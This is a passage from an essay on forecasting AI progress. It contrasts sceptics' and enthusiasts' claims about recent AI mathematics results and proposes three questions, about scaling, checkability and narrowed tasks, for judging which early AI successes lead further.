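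Other sceptics were much more confident. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". On 28 August 2026, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though they accepted that the models were producing stunning results. OpenAI released its 372 results less than six weeks later. By then the gap in solving problems had closed, though people can still argue that mathematicians are better at choosing problems or explaining ideas.

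Some sceptics can never be proved wrong because they keep changing what would convince them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of people who say they will take notice when AI does some particular thing, then name a harder thing once it has. Promoters of AI can also avoid being tested, by making promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls this "deep hype". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, joked in the 1970s that the breakthroughs would take between five and 500 years, a range so wide that the forecast was unlikely to be proved wrong.

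Enthusiasts can overgeneralise from the mathematics results too. In October, Aaronson (2026) said in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the 372 results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. A company that bought an AI system to run its warehouses because of the Riemann hypothesis result would again be relying on the continuity premise.

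### What separated the first steps that led on

Three questions help to explain why some of these successes led to the larger goal and others didn't.

One question is whether the method keeps improving as people make it bigger. Adding words and rules to the 1954 program also added ambiguities, and no amount of data could help a single-layer perceptron with the two lights. In 1961 Minsky thought the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 Samsung phone was about 2.9 million times as fast, but the programs of the 1960s wouldn't have made it intelligent. Language models, by contrast, still had difficulty with school mathematics in mid-2024 but could solve problems meant for top experts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

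Another is whether people can check the answers. Red Sky Alliance's *Solving an Old Math Problem* reports that experts had verified an AI result on a problem open since 1939 by the next morning. Computers can check a proof line by line if someone first translates it into a formal language, and AI systems have recently become good at this translation. Meta claimed in May 2026 to have translated 26 textbooks, but the work was full of errors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that experts concluded the translation had worked. A forecast in May that the whole approach would fail, based on Meta's errors, would have been wrong within four months.

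A check covers only the property it tests. A computer could have confirmed that GPT-5's solutions to the Erdős problems were correct without showing that they were already known. At the A-Lab, the stability calculations could have been correct even though the software misidentified what the robot had made.

The last question is whether people had narrowed the task for the machine. The translation program's designers chose its sentences, and the perceptron had to distinguish only two kinds of card. Olympiad problems are narrower than research because someone has already checked that each has a fairly short solution. But nobody had been able to solve OpenAI's 4,000 problems or the top 100 on Binder's list, and no one had simplified them for a machine.

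| First success | Improved as it grew? | Easy to check? | Narrowed by hand? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 1954 | Not enough | By people who knew both languages | Yes | Another method reached the goal decades later |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Not with one layer | Yes | Yes | Networks with more layers went much further |
| A-Lab, 2023 | Not yet known | Not by its own software | Partly | Disputed discoveries, but a working robot |
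| Olympiad mathematics, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Solutions to hundreds of open problems |

Computer chess shows the limits of these questions. Chess programs improved with faster computers, and anyone can see who has won. Some of the first AI researchers believed that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, but the program could only play chess. Faster computers and easily checked results had helped chess programs reach the goal they were built for, but were no evidence for the broader claim about intelligence.

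The questions also fit these cases partly because we already know the outcomes, and with so few cases it would be easy to find other questions that fit just as well. People could test the original questions properly by answering them for today's demonstrations, publishing the dated answers, and checking in five years which methods had gone further.
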